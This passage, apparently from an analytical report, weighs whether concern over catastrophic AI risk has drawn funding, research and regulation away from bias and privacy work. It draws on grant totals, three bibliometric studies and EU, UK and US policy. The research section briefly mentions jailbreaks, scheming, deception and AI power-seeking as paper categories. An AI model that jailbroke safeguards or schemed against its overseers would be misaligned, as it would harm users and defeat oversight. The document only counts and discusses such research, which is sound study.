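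No funding for work on AI bias and privacy has grown at that rate. In October 2025, ten American foundations launched Humanity AI, a $500 million initiative, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Philanthropic Giants Unite on $500 Million Ethical AI Effort* (2025). Spread evenly over five years, that is $100 million a year. Coefficient Giving committed more than three times that amount in 2025 and expects to commit at least ten times that amount in 2026.

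Even this comparison overstates the funding for everyday harms, because Humanity AI covers much more than bias and privacy. The MacArthur Foundation's announcement, *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*, describes the members as foundations that support the arts, labour, democracy, education and security. In May 2026, the initiative's pooled fund announced its first $18 million, of which $8 million went to named organisations, according to the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026). The Ford Foundation's version of the announcement lists $500,000 to help journalists report on AI, the same amount for guidance to colleges, and $3 million for a project that gives communities a say in how AI is built and used. The other $10 million is for an open call, which Humanity AI (2026) launched on 10 September for work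 on education, labour and culture. A project on biased marking software might qualify, but none of this $10 million is reserved for bias or privacy.

| Funder | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million in 2025; over $1 billion expected in 2026 | Technical AI safety, security and building up the field; biosecurity is separate |
| Humanity AI, announced by the MacArthur Foundation and others | $500 million over five years from October 2025 | Democracy, labour, education, culture, security |
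| Gates Foundation, reported by allAfrica | At least $1 billion over two years from 2026 | Access to AI, mainly tools for education and health care |

The Gates Foundation's total in the last row is a poor measure of funding for work on everyday harms. The foundation presents its plan as a matter of fairness, and some of the money will pay for data in languages that current models handle badly. But four-fifths is for education and health care, including AI tutors and diagnostic tools, according to allAfrica's *Gates Foundation Commits U.S.$1 Billion to Help Build and Deliver Equitable AI* (2026). Counting the full amount on the everyday harms side would make the two agendas look almost equally well funded, though very little of it would go to people who audit hiring software.

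Totals for AI safety are uncertain too. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, lists 11 funders whose figures add up to roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion expected for 2026. Many of the figures are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because one funder gives to another. The 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is $400 million rather than $351 million because it adds up published grants from two funds. The bulletin lists $60 million for AI safety from Longview Philanthropy, but Longview reported directing over $50 million in 2025, a total that appears to include work on nuclear weapons. The 2026 forecast also includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, whose programme covers AI's effects on young people as well as biosecurity and cybersecurity.

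None of these uncertainties is big enough to reverse the trend. Philanthropy for catastrophic risk has grown much faster than comparable funding for bias and privacy, so the share going to these everyday harms has very probably fallen.

Grunewald's grant records show that two critics of present harms received more from the Ford Foundation after the surge of 2023 than before it. The Algorithmic Justice League received $570,000 for five years in 2021 and $1.33 million for three years in August 2023, nearly four times as much per year. DAIR's grant rose from about $330,000 a year to $550,000. As Grunewald noted, foundations can take months to approve a grant, so these decisions may have begun before the surge. Still, the grants make a sudden collapse in funding unlikely.

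The money also comes from different people. Neither Ford nor MacArthur appears among the bulletin's funders, and most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving attributes its expansion to rapid progress in AI and to the new donors it expects. It is also increasing its grants for global health and farm animals. Without its worry about AI catastrophe, it would more likely have spent the extra hundreds of millions on causes like those than on research on discrimination.

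Foundations could still have turned down privacy groups because their boards now prefer AI safety. They don't announce such rejections, and lists of grants include only successful applications. These totals also exclude public money. A fair comparison would add the budgets of government AI safety institutes to one side and the AI work of data protection authorities and equality bodies to the other, which could change which agenda looks better funded.

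## What research papers show about the two fields

Published papers show what researchers work on, and three studies have sorted thousands of them into AI safety and AI ethics. Silva and Oduro counted each field's papers year by year. Roytburg and Miller mapped who writes papers with whom, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined whether authors in one field discuss the other.

| | Silva and Oduro | Roytburg and Miller | Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh |
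|---|---|---|---|
| Papers searched | 69,290 | 102,329 | 3,555 |
| Papers counted as safety or ethics | 6,408 | 6,442 | 3,555 |
| Sources | Ten conferences, 2020 to 2025 | Twelve conferences, 2020 to 2025 | Two ethics conferences since 2018; a collection of peer-reviewed safety papers, plus papers and preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers |
| What counts as safety | Work on highly capable systems | Also robustness and explanation of ordinary models | Whatever the safety collection and laboratories published on the subject |

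### Safety grew fast, and ethics grew too

Silva and Oduro covered four conferences on machine learning, three on language technology and three on AI ethics. The seven that don't specialise in ethics, which they call mainstream venues, published 97.5% of the papers.

A language model read each paper's title and abstract and sorted it into one of four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explanation, or other machine learning. It was instructed to keep a paper as safety or ethics when unsure. A second version of the model then reread the 8,374 papers the first had kept and scored how central safety or ethics was to each. Silva and Oduro dropped the papers that treated the topic as minor, which left 2,182 on safety and 4,226 on ethics.

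| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All accepted papers | 6,946 | 20,160 |
| Safety papers | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| Ethics papers | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) |
| Ethics as a share of the two fields together | 90% | 49% |

The number of safety papers grew 38-fold. Most of that growth came late, with 160 papers in 2023 and 580 in 2024. The number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled while the conferences nearly tripled in size. Ethics papers made up roughly 5 to 7% of all papers every year.

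Ethics papers fell as a share of ethics and safety papers combined, but rose slightly as a share of research as a whole. Within ethics, fairness stayed near 40% of papers and privacy near 22%, so newer subjects such as copyright did not reduce the share of either.

To check the labels, Silva and Oduro ran a second language model, from another developer, on samples of the papers. In the first stage, the two models agreed on 98% of papers about whether to keep them. In the second, they agreed on 85% about whether the concern was central enough. That is less impressive than it sounds, because most papers pass this test and two careless coders would often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

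kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The second-stage kappa was 0.46, which implies that chance alone would produce agreement on about 72% of papers. One author then judged the papers where the models differed, and agreed with the study's own model in 29 of 34 disagreements about this label. Nobody checked for papers where both models made the same mistake.

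Such errors are far too small to explain a rise from 0.5% to 6.4%, and the count before the second stage rises in the same way. The ethics figure moves only between about 5% and 7%, so errors could matter there.

### Ethics at the mainstream conferences

Any competition between the two fields for space or researchers would most likely show up at the mainstream conferences, where 97% of safety papers appear. In 2025 these conferences accepted 1,255 safety papers and 836 ethics papers. Silva and Oduro write that ethics "fell to 4.2%" of the papers there, which readers could easily mistake for a decline since 2020.

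Their other figures make that unlikely. The three ethics conferences accepted 138 papers in 2020. If all 138 were ethics papers, the remaining 180 ethics papers made up 2.6% of mainstream papers that year, and if none were, the share was 4.7%. Over the whole period, about 85% of papers at the ethics conferences counted as ethics, and at that rate ethics papers made up about 3% of mainstream papers in 2020. For 2020 to 2024 together, the share works out at 4.1%, slightly below the 2025 figure. The fall must therefore be from a peak between 2020 and 2025.

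The share of ethics papers recently dipped from a peak at about the same time as safety papers surged, which might be a sign of displacement. But all ten conferences together accepted 39% more papers in 2025 than in 2024, so the number of ethics papers may still have grown.

Together, safety and ethics grew from 5% of all papers in 2020 to 12% in 2025. Arithmetically, safety's larger share came from other machine learning research, such as work on faster or more accurate models. This counts against the simple view that the two fields divide a fixed share of papers.

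None of this shows how many ethics papers there would have been if safety had not grown. Safety's growth may have reduced the 2025 total of 1,213, if students gave up work on bias after seeing which laboratories were hiring. It may also have raised the total, if reviewers used to papers on jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) became more willing to accept papers on stereotypes.

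Chatbots also gave both fields something new to study, so a better test would compare conferences. If ethics research slowed mainly at the conferences where safety research grew fastest, displacement would be more plausible. Silva and Oduro plan to release their data, so someone could try this.

### Where the line around safety falls

Silva and Oduro count a paper as safety research if it is about aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. They took this narrow definition from companies' safety policies and the field's research agendas. Roytburg and Miller also include work on making ordinary models robust, estimating their uncertainty and explaining their decisions.

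Silva and Oduro compared their labels with Roytburg and Miller's on 4,317 papers that appear in both studies. They agreed with 81% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics labels but only 27% of the safety labels. They had put 31% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller labeled as safety under reliability, and 32% under other machine learning, where "safe" often has an unrelated technical meaning.

The choice of definition changes the apparent size of the fields. In Silva and Oduro's count, ethics has nearly twice as many papers as safety over the six years. In Roytburg and Miller's, the fields are almost equal, with 2,959 papers purely on ethics and 2,874 purely on safety. The definition probably affects the trend too. Few systems were "highly capable" in 2020, so a narrow definition of safety starts with almost no papers. A broad definition would start with more and show less than 38-fold growth.

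The narrow definition also needs rules for borderline papers. Silva and Oduro count methods for protecting privacy as ethics, but attacks that extract data from a large language model as safety. A paper showing that a chatbot leaks medical records therefore counts as safety, even though privacy campaigners would be the people most interested in it. Each paper gets only one class, so work that serves both agendas appears to benefit only one.

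Definitions also account for part of the study's most striking contrast, which is that 11% of safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. The coding instructions excluded catastrophic risk and general references to harmful content, so an abstract that warned of human extinction and named no other harm would count as not mentioning harm to people. Silva and Oduro also define ethics as research on harms to people and groups, so a high figure for ethics abstracts is to be expected.

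The two fields also differ in their methods. About 94% of safety papers rely on automated measurements. Roughly 1% use evidence from participants, compared with 10% of ethics papers. A researcher who only runs benchmarks is unlikely to learn how a model's refusal affects the person who asked the question.

Race appears in 8 of the 2,182 safety papers, and 6 of those mention it only as a feature of a dataset. None mentions Black communities. This is the main evidence for Silva and Oduro's argument about whose harm counts as a catastrophe. They acknowledge that the count is low partly because they classify a paper on social bias in a language model as ethics unless it treats the bias mainly as a safety problem.

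They offer three measures that they consider independent of the labels: how often safety papers mention race, what vocabulary authors use for racial harm, and where papers on race appear. The first is not really independent, since most papers on racial bias will already have been labeled as ethics. Where papers appear is stronger evidence. Of 254 papers that focus on race, 139 appeared at the three ethics conferences, which publish 2.5% of all the papers, and only 30 at the four machine learning conferences.

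The trend in this research matters more to the distraction claim than its label does. Ethics papers that focus on race rose from 17 in 2020 to 69 in 2025, and stayed at 5 to 7% of ethics research throughout. Research on race is a small field and hasn't spread to the conferences where safety research is growing, but it did not shrink as safety research grew.

### Few safety papers are about catastrophe

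The public argument is about AI that escapes control or helps someone start a pandemic, but Silva and Oduro found very little about either in the conference papers. Only 28 safety papers, or 1.3%, are mainly about keeping control of AI systems, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk, and just one of the 28 is about biological risk.

Almost three-quarters of safety papers belong to three other subjects:

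- interpretability, with 761 papers;
- red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses, with 422;
- alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as intended, with 398.

The 1.3% figure partly reflects how the papers were classified. Each paper has one main subject, so a study of jailbreaks that extract instructions for a weapon would probably count as red-teaming. The corpus also leaves out workshops, preprints and company reports, where safety researchers publish much of their newest work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who did include preprints and laboratories' own papers, used the label for risks from instrumental goals (such as an AI system seeking power as a means to something else) 120 times, but the label for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons only 21 times.

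Most of the growth in safety research has been in work on attacking, defending and restricting models, rather than on extinction. This work rose from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025, while interpretability fell from 56% to about a third. If safety has taken researchers away from bias and privacy, most of them now study how chatbots go wrong and how to prevent it. Some of that work also protects people from everyday harms, since a jailbreak that gets a chatbot to give bomb-making instructions can also get it to reveal a stranger's address.

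### Who writes with whom

A co-authorship network has a point for each researcher and a link between any two who have written a paper together. If nearly all links join people in the same field, the fields are separate, at least in co-authorship.

Roytburg and Miller selected papers with 216 keywords and then had a language model discard those that were not about safety or ethics. They needed the second step because, in a test on unrelated papers, the safety keywords wrongly matched 41% and the ethics keywords 56%. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions. They agreed with each other on 111, and one agreed with the model on 109 and the other on 113. Roytburg and Miller report the agreement between the two people as a kappa of 0.925, but 111 out of 120 is 92.5%, so the figure appears to be raw agreement, uncorrected for chance.

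They then labelled each paper by whether it matched safety keywords, ethics keywords or both, and labelled each author by combining the labels of their papers. The network contains the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers.

The study found that 83.1% of links between authors were within one field. Among links involving a safety author, 73.5% were with another safety author, and the equivalent figure for ethics was 68.2%. The overall percentage is higher than both because a link between the fields counts against each field's figure but only once in the total. In a network of 100 links, about 47 would be between two safety authors, 36 between two ethics authors and 17 between the fields.

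That leaves no links for the authors whose work mixes the two fields, though they make up 51% of the network. Roytburg and Miller do not explain whether they left these authors out or assigned each one to the nearer field. The keyword lists may also exaggerate how many authors mix the two, because the safety list includes ordinary words such as "testing" and "validation", which an ethics paper could easily contain.

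A high percentage could arise by chance, so Roytburg and Miller compared the real network with two kinds of randomised network, called null models. In one, they kept every link but shuffled the field labels among the authors, to see how many links would fall within one field if fields had no bearing on who works with whom. In the other, they kept each author's number of links but changed who was linked to whom, in case a few very prolific authors were producing the pattern. The real network was more divided than either kind, and the difference was larger than chance would explain.

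Neither comparison accounts for a circularity in the labels. When two people write a safety paper together, the paper links them and also makes both more likely to be labelled as safety researchers, so some links within a field are guaranteed. Labelling authors only by papers they wrote without each other would avoid this. It would also help to compare other pairs of fields, since researchers on speech and on robotics presumably don't write many papers together either.

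A small group of authors connects safety and ethics research, but mostly because a few people have many collaborators in co-authorship networks generally. Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers, and found that the best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of them. With the safety and ethics labels shuffled, the figure was still 86.4%, so very little of the concentration comes from the divide between the two fields.

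They also measured how many pairs of authors a chain of five links or fewer could connect:

| Pair of authors | Connected within five links |
|---|---|
| Two safety authors | 23.6% |
| Two ethics authors | 15.0% |
| One from each field | 16.9% |
| One from each field, with labels shuffled | 21.5% |

The two fields are further apart than would be expected by chance. But ethics authors are slightly better connected to safety authors than to one another, so part of the apparent distance between the fields comes from ethics research being scattered.

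The separation between the fields also doesn't show whether they compete. If they shared no researchers, the growth of safety could not pull established researchers away from ethics, though it could still attract students and money. The trade-off is most direct for people who work on both, because each of them could write the next paper on either subject. Tracking their papers by year would show whether they wrote less on ethics as they wrote more on safety. Roytburg and Miller pooled all six years, so their figures can't show this, or whether the fields have moved apart.

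### Do authors discuss the other field?

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted papers into four modes of engagement. They had a language model read each paper's full text and separately score, from 1 to 4, how directly the authors discuss the other field's positions and how far they bring the two fields' concerns together. A score of 3 or more counted as high.

| Mode | Discusses the other field | Combines their concerns | Ethics papers | Safety papers | Total |
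|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Little | Little | 96.0% | 94.8% | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Little | Much | 1.4% | 2.7% | 72 |
| Critical bridging | Much | Much | 1.2% | 2.1% | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | Much | Little | 1.5% | 0.3% | 32 |

95.4% of papers were disengaged, and three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never referred to the other field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but their scoring can't detect a refusal. They instructed the model to give the lowest engagement score to any paper that did not address the other field, even if it covered topics from both. An engineer who writes about robots with noisy sensors may have no reason to bring up discrimination.

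The scores are also hard to reproduce. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves, including all 172 that the model had first placed outside disengagement. Their initial agreement with the model, measured by kappa, was 0.48 for discussing the other field and 0.38 for combining concerns. They then read the model's reasons wherever the scores differed and changed their own scores if persuaded. This raised the kappas to 0.68 and 0.62. The higher figures show that people can come to accept the model's judgement, but not that they would have reached it independently. Because they checked only 100 of the thousands of papers classed as disengaged, they may have missed some real engagement.

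Still, open hostility is rare in this literature. Of the 32 confrontational papers, 26 come from ethics and 6 from safety. One argues that fears about loss of control assume abilities that existing systems often lack. Another makes a version of the distraction claim. The quarrel of 2023 took place mostly in open letters, editorials and interviews, which are not in this collection. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that the collection may also leave out discussions on social media and on forums where safety researchers talk.

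Flat rejection of a risk or remedy is unusual, even among the 163 papers not classified as disengagement. Another language model recorded 1,254 positions that papers took on the risks and remedies central to them. Of these positions, 71% endorsed the risk or remedy, 26% accepted it with conditions and only 1.4% contested it. Nobody compared the model's coding with an independent reading.

### Problems that both fields study

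Researchers who never mention each other may still be working on the same problem. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used titles and abstracts to label the risks and remedies in every paper, and looked for ethics papers that fitted safety categories and safety papers that fitted ethics categories. They found several shared problems, including opaque models, poor tests and the question of whose values a system should follow.

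| Shared problem | What ethics researchers ask | What safety researchers ask |
|---|---|---|
| New data differ from the training data | Does a fair model become unfair? | Does the model stop working properly? |
| Nobody knows where training data came from | Who is accountable for stolen or abusive material? | What has the model memorised, and what can it do as a result? |
| Designers misjudge what a system should do | How do misunderstandings between people and AI arise? | Does the system pursue the wrong goal? |
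| Governance is weak | Who is liable for harm? | Is the system reliable throughout its life? |
| People misuse AI | How can we stop impersonation and unethical commands? | How can we make models resist attacks? |

One author assigned all these labels and no second person labelled independently, so the exact overlap is uncertain. The general pattern is still plausible. For example, a hospital whose patient population changes after it installs a model has to worry about both accuracy and fairness, and one good system could monitor both.

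The overlap is smaller for remedies. Discrimination appears as a risk in 42 to 50% of papers in the three rarer modes, compared with 35% of disengaged papers. But only 18 to 25% of them work on measuring or reducing unfairness, compared with 30% of disengaged papers. None of these differences is statistically significant on its own, but they suggest that papers that reach across the divide discuss discrimination more often than they work on reducing it.

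Neither field specializes in the safety of many AI systems acting together, and only six papers that engage with both fields address it. Safety researchers have warned that a group of systems can be unsafe even if each one is safe, and ethics researchers have warned that agents built from the same parts may all fail in the same way. Among the papers that bridge the fields, 13 of the 38 from safety address auditing and public oversight, compared with only 1 of the 21 from ethics, even though auditing is an established specialism in ethics.

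The two literatures are nevertheless becoming more alike, mainly because safety papers have moved towards the typical ethics paper. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found this by converting each paper's text into numbers that represent its meaning and measuring how close the fields were in each year. Safety researchers may be taking up subjects that used to belong to ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also suggest that the similarity could come from researchers in both fields using the same AI writing tools, which make their prose sound the same.

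## What laws and government institutes cover

Over the past two years, European and American governments have postponed or weakened protections against bias while keeping or adding rules for the most capable models. We would expect this if attention to catastrophic risk had displaced attention to everyday harms, but it could have other causes. Legislators and officials usually leave a record of their reasons, and reporters often find out who lobbied them, so the causes of a change in policy are easier to trace than those of a change in news coverage or research papers.

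### The EU AI Act's two tracks

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, regulates some AI systems by their use and some AI models by their capabilities. A system is high-risk if it has a listed sensitive use, such as hiring, education, credit or law enforcement, or if it is a safety component in a product such as a lift. The provider of a high-risk system must manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, examine the training data for bias and make it possible for people to oversee the system.

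EU law places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. They must assess and reduce the systemic risks and report serious incidents. A model poses systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, which the law presumes if training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

| | High-risk systems | General-purpose models with systemic risk |
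|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Everyday harms and product safety | Mostly catastrophic risk |
| Who works out the details | European standards bodies | Independent experts, in a code of practice |
| Who enforces the rules | Mostly national authorities | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Original start | August 2026, or August 2027 for products | Duties in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 |
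| Start after the 2026 amendment | December 2027, or August 2028 for products | Unchanged |

The European Commission's first proposal for the AI Act, in April 2021, had no rules on systemic risk. Negotiators added them in 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT, and kept the rules on high-risk systems. At that stage, the new rules on catastrophic risk did not visibly displace any others.

### Discrimination and privacy in the code of practice

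The code of practice turns the systemic risk duties into concrete steps. According to the text reproduced in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the Act, but adhering to it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance.

The drafters had to decide which risks every signatory must examine, and digital rights groups thought they chose too few. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes negative effects on fundamental rights, and its explanatory recitals mention harmful bias, discrimination and loss of privacy. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) pointed out that the third draft left all of these off the mandatory list. The drafters put them in a separate list of risks that companies might consider.

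In a joint letter published by CDT (2025), civil-society groups complained that fundamental rights now appeared in the draft only "on an informational basis". They also cited the International AI Safety Report to argue that the draft departed from the international consensus. That argument has weakened since the report dropped its sections on bias and privacy in 2026.

The drafters partly accommodated the critics in the final version of July 2025. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, explains that signatories must look for possible systemic risks in several categories, including fundamental rights, where the examples include discrimination and privacy. But four risks still have a higher status because every signatory must treat them as systemic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

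The difference matters most at the first step, when a signatory identifies which risks are systemic. It may consider discrimination and conclude that it isn't systemic, which it can't do with weapons. If it does identify discrimination as a systemic risk, it has to analyse the risk, decide what level is acceptable and report to the AI Office before release, just as it would for weapons.

Such a conclusion would often be easy to defend, because a systemic risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and small, old models give biased answers too. Critics can reply that the same definition also counts a model's reach, and that a bias in a chatbot with 100 million users affects far more people than the same bias in an obscure program. Some EU legislators took this view, arguing that once a model counts as posing systemic risk, its effects on rights need no further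 test of severity.

The code therefore ranks catastrophic risks above discrimination and privacy, more openly than the Bletchley declaration did. The systemic risk rules exist largely because legislators worried about very capable models. Without that worry, discrimination would not necessarily have come first, because there might have been no list of systemic risks at all. The ranking would also have mattered less if the rules for hiring and credit software had started in August 2026, as the Act required.

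### Why the EU postponed the rules on high-risk systems

In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which moved the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and those for systems embedded in products to 2 August 2028. The rules on general-purpose models stayed on schedule, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes. The Commission can therefore enforce a developer's duty to assess whether its model could help with weapons 16 months before anyone can enforce the Act's bias checks on hiring software.

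The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) give two main reasons for amending the Act. Standards bodies were late with the technical standards that set out how companies can comply, and member states were late in setting up the authorities and assessment bodies that would check compliance. These delays had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

The European Commission had given similar reasons for its proposal in November 2025, adding that guidance was missing. It wanted the start date to depend on when standards or other support became available, but legislators chose fixed dates. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, denied that the EU was backing down from the rules.

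Independent observers accept part of this explanation. The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity* reports that the IT lawyer Joerg Heidrich called the delay inevitable because companies could not realistically have met the August 2026 date. The official account leaves out how hard industry had pushed. Caroli (2026), who helped negotiate the original Act, describes this pressure in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*. Manufacturers wanted regulated products such as machinery, toys and medical devices removed from the Act. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, lobbied other governments and the Commission on their behalf and won support from France and Italy. In the end, only machinery, one of twelve sectors, left the Act's direct scope.

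Competitiveness was also an open motive. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, a press release on the final vote, presents the law as a step towards a more competitive Europe and part of a drive to simplify rules across the economy. The same drive produced packages on farming, chemicals and cars, so it is unlikely to have started with fear of superintelligence.

Catastrophic risk is absent from all these accounts. The regulatory-capture argument is about AI laboratories, but they are not the main beneficiaries of the delay. Machine makers have their own reasons to dislike the rules on high-risk systems, regardless of their views on extinction risk.

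Work on catastrophic risk could still have contributed to the delay if the Commission's AI Office moved staff from guidance for high-risk systems to general-purpose models. The office worked on both, while standards bodies and national authorities had little to do with the code of practice. Records of how the office divided its staff could show whether this happened.

The same problem could now get worse. The Omnibus gives the AI Office sole responsibility for many systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, with exceptions for areas such as policing and finance. The office may soon have to choose between investigating a dangerous model and investigating a biased product. Legislators seem to have foreseen a shortage, since they asked the Commission to give the office enough permanent, expert staff.

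### What the delay costs, and what everyday harms gained

Some systems may never have to comply. Joana Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, explains that the rules don't apply to systems already on the market unless someone substantially changes them, though systems for public authorities must comply eventually. A company that starts selling hiring software in November 2027 could avoid the duties indefinitely by not substantially changing its design. Each month of delay lets companies release more exempt systems, and the exemption gives them a reason to release products before the rules take effect.

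Soares also reports that two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, analysed the Commission's meetings in 2025 and found that 69% were with business groups and 16% with non-governmental organisations. Unequal access is not the same as influence, but the figures fit Caroli's account of the negotiations.

Meanwhile, older law still applies. An employer that rejects women because of biased software can break EU equality law, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits decisions that computers make alone. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied that limit to credit scores that lenders rely on heavily. But these rules depend largely on someone suspecting a problem and complaining. The AI Act's duties would have required providers to check for bias before selling a system.

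This existing protection may also have made the delay easier to accept, since no politician had to argue that discrimination should go unregulated. But the protection isn't secure, and Caroli warns that a second proposal, the Data Omnibus, could do more damage by narrowing the definition of personal data and making it easier to train AI on such data.

The Omnibus also added protection against everyday harms. From 2 December 2026, the EU bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. Parliament and the member states added the ban after Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, produced sexual deepfakes in what Caroli describes as millions of cases.

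She adds that the left, a minority in the European Parliament, chose to use its political capital on this ban, which gave the right more room to press industry's demands. This is the clearest trade in the EU record, and it didn't involve catastrophic risk. Legislators gained protection against one everyday harm but had less bargaining power to defend the rules on others.

Checking for bias can also conflict with protecting privacy. A company usually needs to know people's ethnicity to find out whether software treats ethnic groups differently, and EU law protects that information as especially sensitive. The original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data for bias checks in exceptional cases. Legislators have now extended this permission to other AI systems and models, and to the organisations that use them, where strictly necessary and with safeguards. Civil-society groups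 objected because more organisations would collect sensitive data.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the delay from the other side, arguing that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real". Caroli would partly agree, since she finds the core duties substantially unchanged. Unless legislators postpone those duties again, the loss is limited to the 16-month delay and the systems companies put on the market before the deadline.

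### The UK institute leaves bias to others

On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

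The institute had done some work on bias before. In February 2024 it described a test in which a language model's career advice to a teenager changed with the parents' wealth. It is unclear how much of this work ended under the new remit, because the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that the institute's work would not change. Either bias was not a large part of that work by then, or he was wrong and a well-funded public laboratory with rare access to unreleased models stopped testing them for bias.

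This is better evidence for the distraction claim than anything in the EU record, because one public body with one budget chose between the two agendas and said so. But it doesn't show that greater worry about catastrophe caused the choice. The government presented the new name as part of its plan for economic growth. It also grouped bias with freedom of speech, which is unusual in British administration but familiar in Washington, where conservatives had attacked work on bias and misinformation as censorship. Vice President Vance had criticised European regulation in Paris that week. Ministers plausibly wanted to reassure the Americans, though this is an inference from timing and wording.

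Other British bodies were already responsible for bias and privacy, though they lacked the institute's early access to frontier models. The Equality Act 2010 bans discrimination whether or not a computer is involved, and the Information Commissioner's Office enforces data protection law. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which was meant to get more economic value out of data, loosened the limits on fully automated decisions. That change directly concerns everyday harms but has no apparent connection with catastrophic risk.

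### American agencies drop fairness and safety

On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which covered both agendas. The changes then extended to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes voluntary technical guidance and housed the US AI Safety Institute.

In March 2025, Wired reported that NIST had sent the institute's research partners a new agreement. It no longer mentioned "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness", and it asked partners to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". In June, the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In July, the White House recommended in its AI Action Plan that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change and "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion" from its AI Risk Management Framework,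 a 2023 guide that named fairness and privacy among the characteristics of a trustworthy system.

Officials deleted the terms "safety" and "fairness" together, which is not what one would expect if catastrophic risk had pushed fairness out. They did keep some of the work on catastrophic risk under another name. The centre still examines models for dangers involving cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, which the administration treats as matters of national security. The government's programme had no other heading for fairness, so that work ended when officials dropped the term.

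US federal policy still uses the word "bias", but with a different meaning. In July 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are free of ideological bias, and gave diversity and inclusion as the main example. Under the older meaning, a researcher would check whether a hiring tool scores Black applicants lower than equally qualified White ones. A researcher using the new meaning might instead check whether a chatbot favours left-wing opinions, which would not necessarily help applicants whom a biased hiring tool had rejected.

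Opposition to diversity programmes explains these changes better than worry about catastrophe does, partly because the same opposition affected areas that don't involve AI. In April 2025, Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, meaning practices that look neutral but disadvantage a protected group. Biased algorithms often work this way, as the hospital algorithm did. Older discrimination law is therefore a weaker safeguard in the United States than its text suggests, although individuals can still sue under many statutes and states can enforce their own laws.

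### Frontier laws and everyday harms in the American states

There is little federal law on either agenda, but states have passed their own laws. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws that focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). All three have also legislated on everyday harms.

| State | Frontier AI | Examples of laws on everyday harms |
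|---|---|---|
| California | SB 53, signed in September 2025 | Rules for companion chatbots; a 2026 ban on firing decisions made by AI alone |
| New York | RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 | Rules for companion chatbots |
| Illinois | SB 315 | A ban on AI discrimination in employment, in force since January 2026 |
| Colorado | None | AI Act on discrimination, passed in 2024 and postponed in 2025 |

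SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, and it bars them from punishing employees who warn of catastrophic danger. The law defines a catastrophe as an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A biased hiring tool, however widely used, would not normally count as one.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has treated the two agendas differently from one year to the next. In 2024 he vetoed SB 1047, a frontier AI bill stricter than the later SB 53, having signed 17 other bills on generative AI in the previous month, several of them about deepfakes. In 2025 he signed SB 53. Two weeks later he vetoed a bill that would have limited employers' use of AI to discipline and dismiss workers, objecting that it was too broad and that the state's privacy agency was already writing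 rules. The ban on AI-only firing decisions followed in 2026. Taken alone, the 2025 decisions might suggest that catastrophic risk took priority over workers' rights in California, but the 2024 decisions suggest the reverse.

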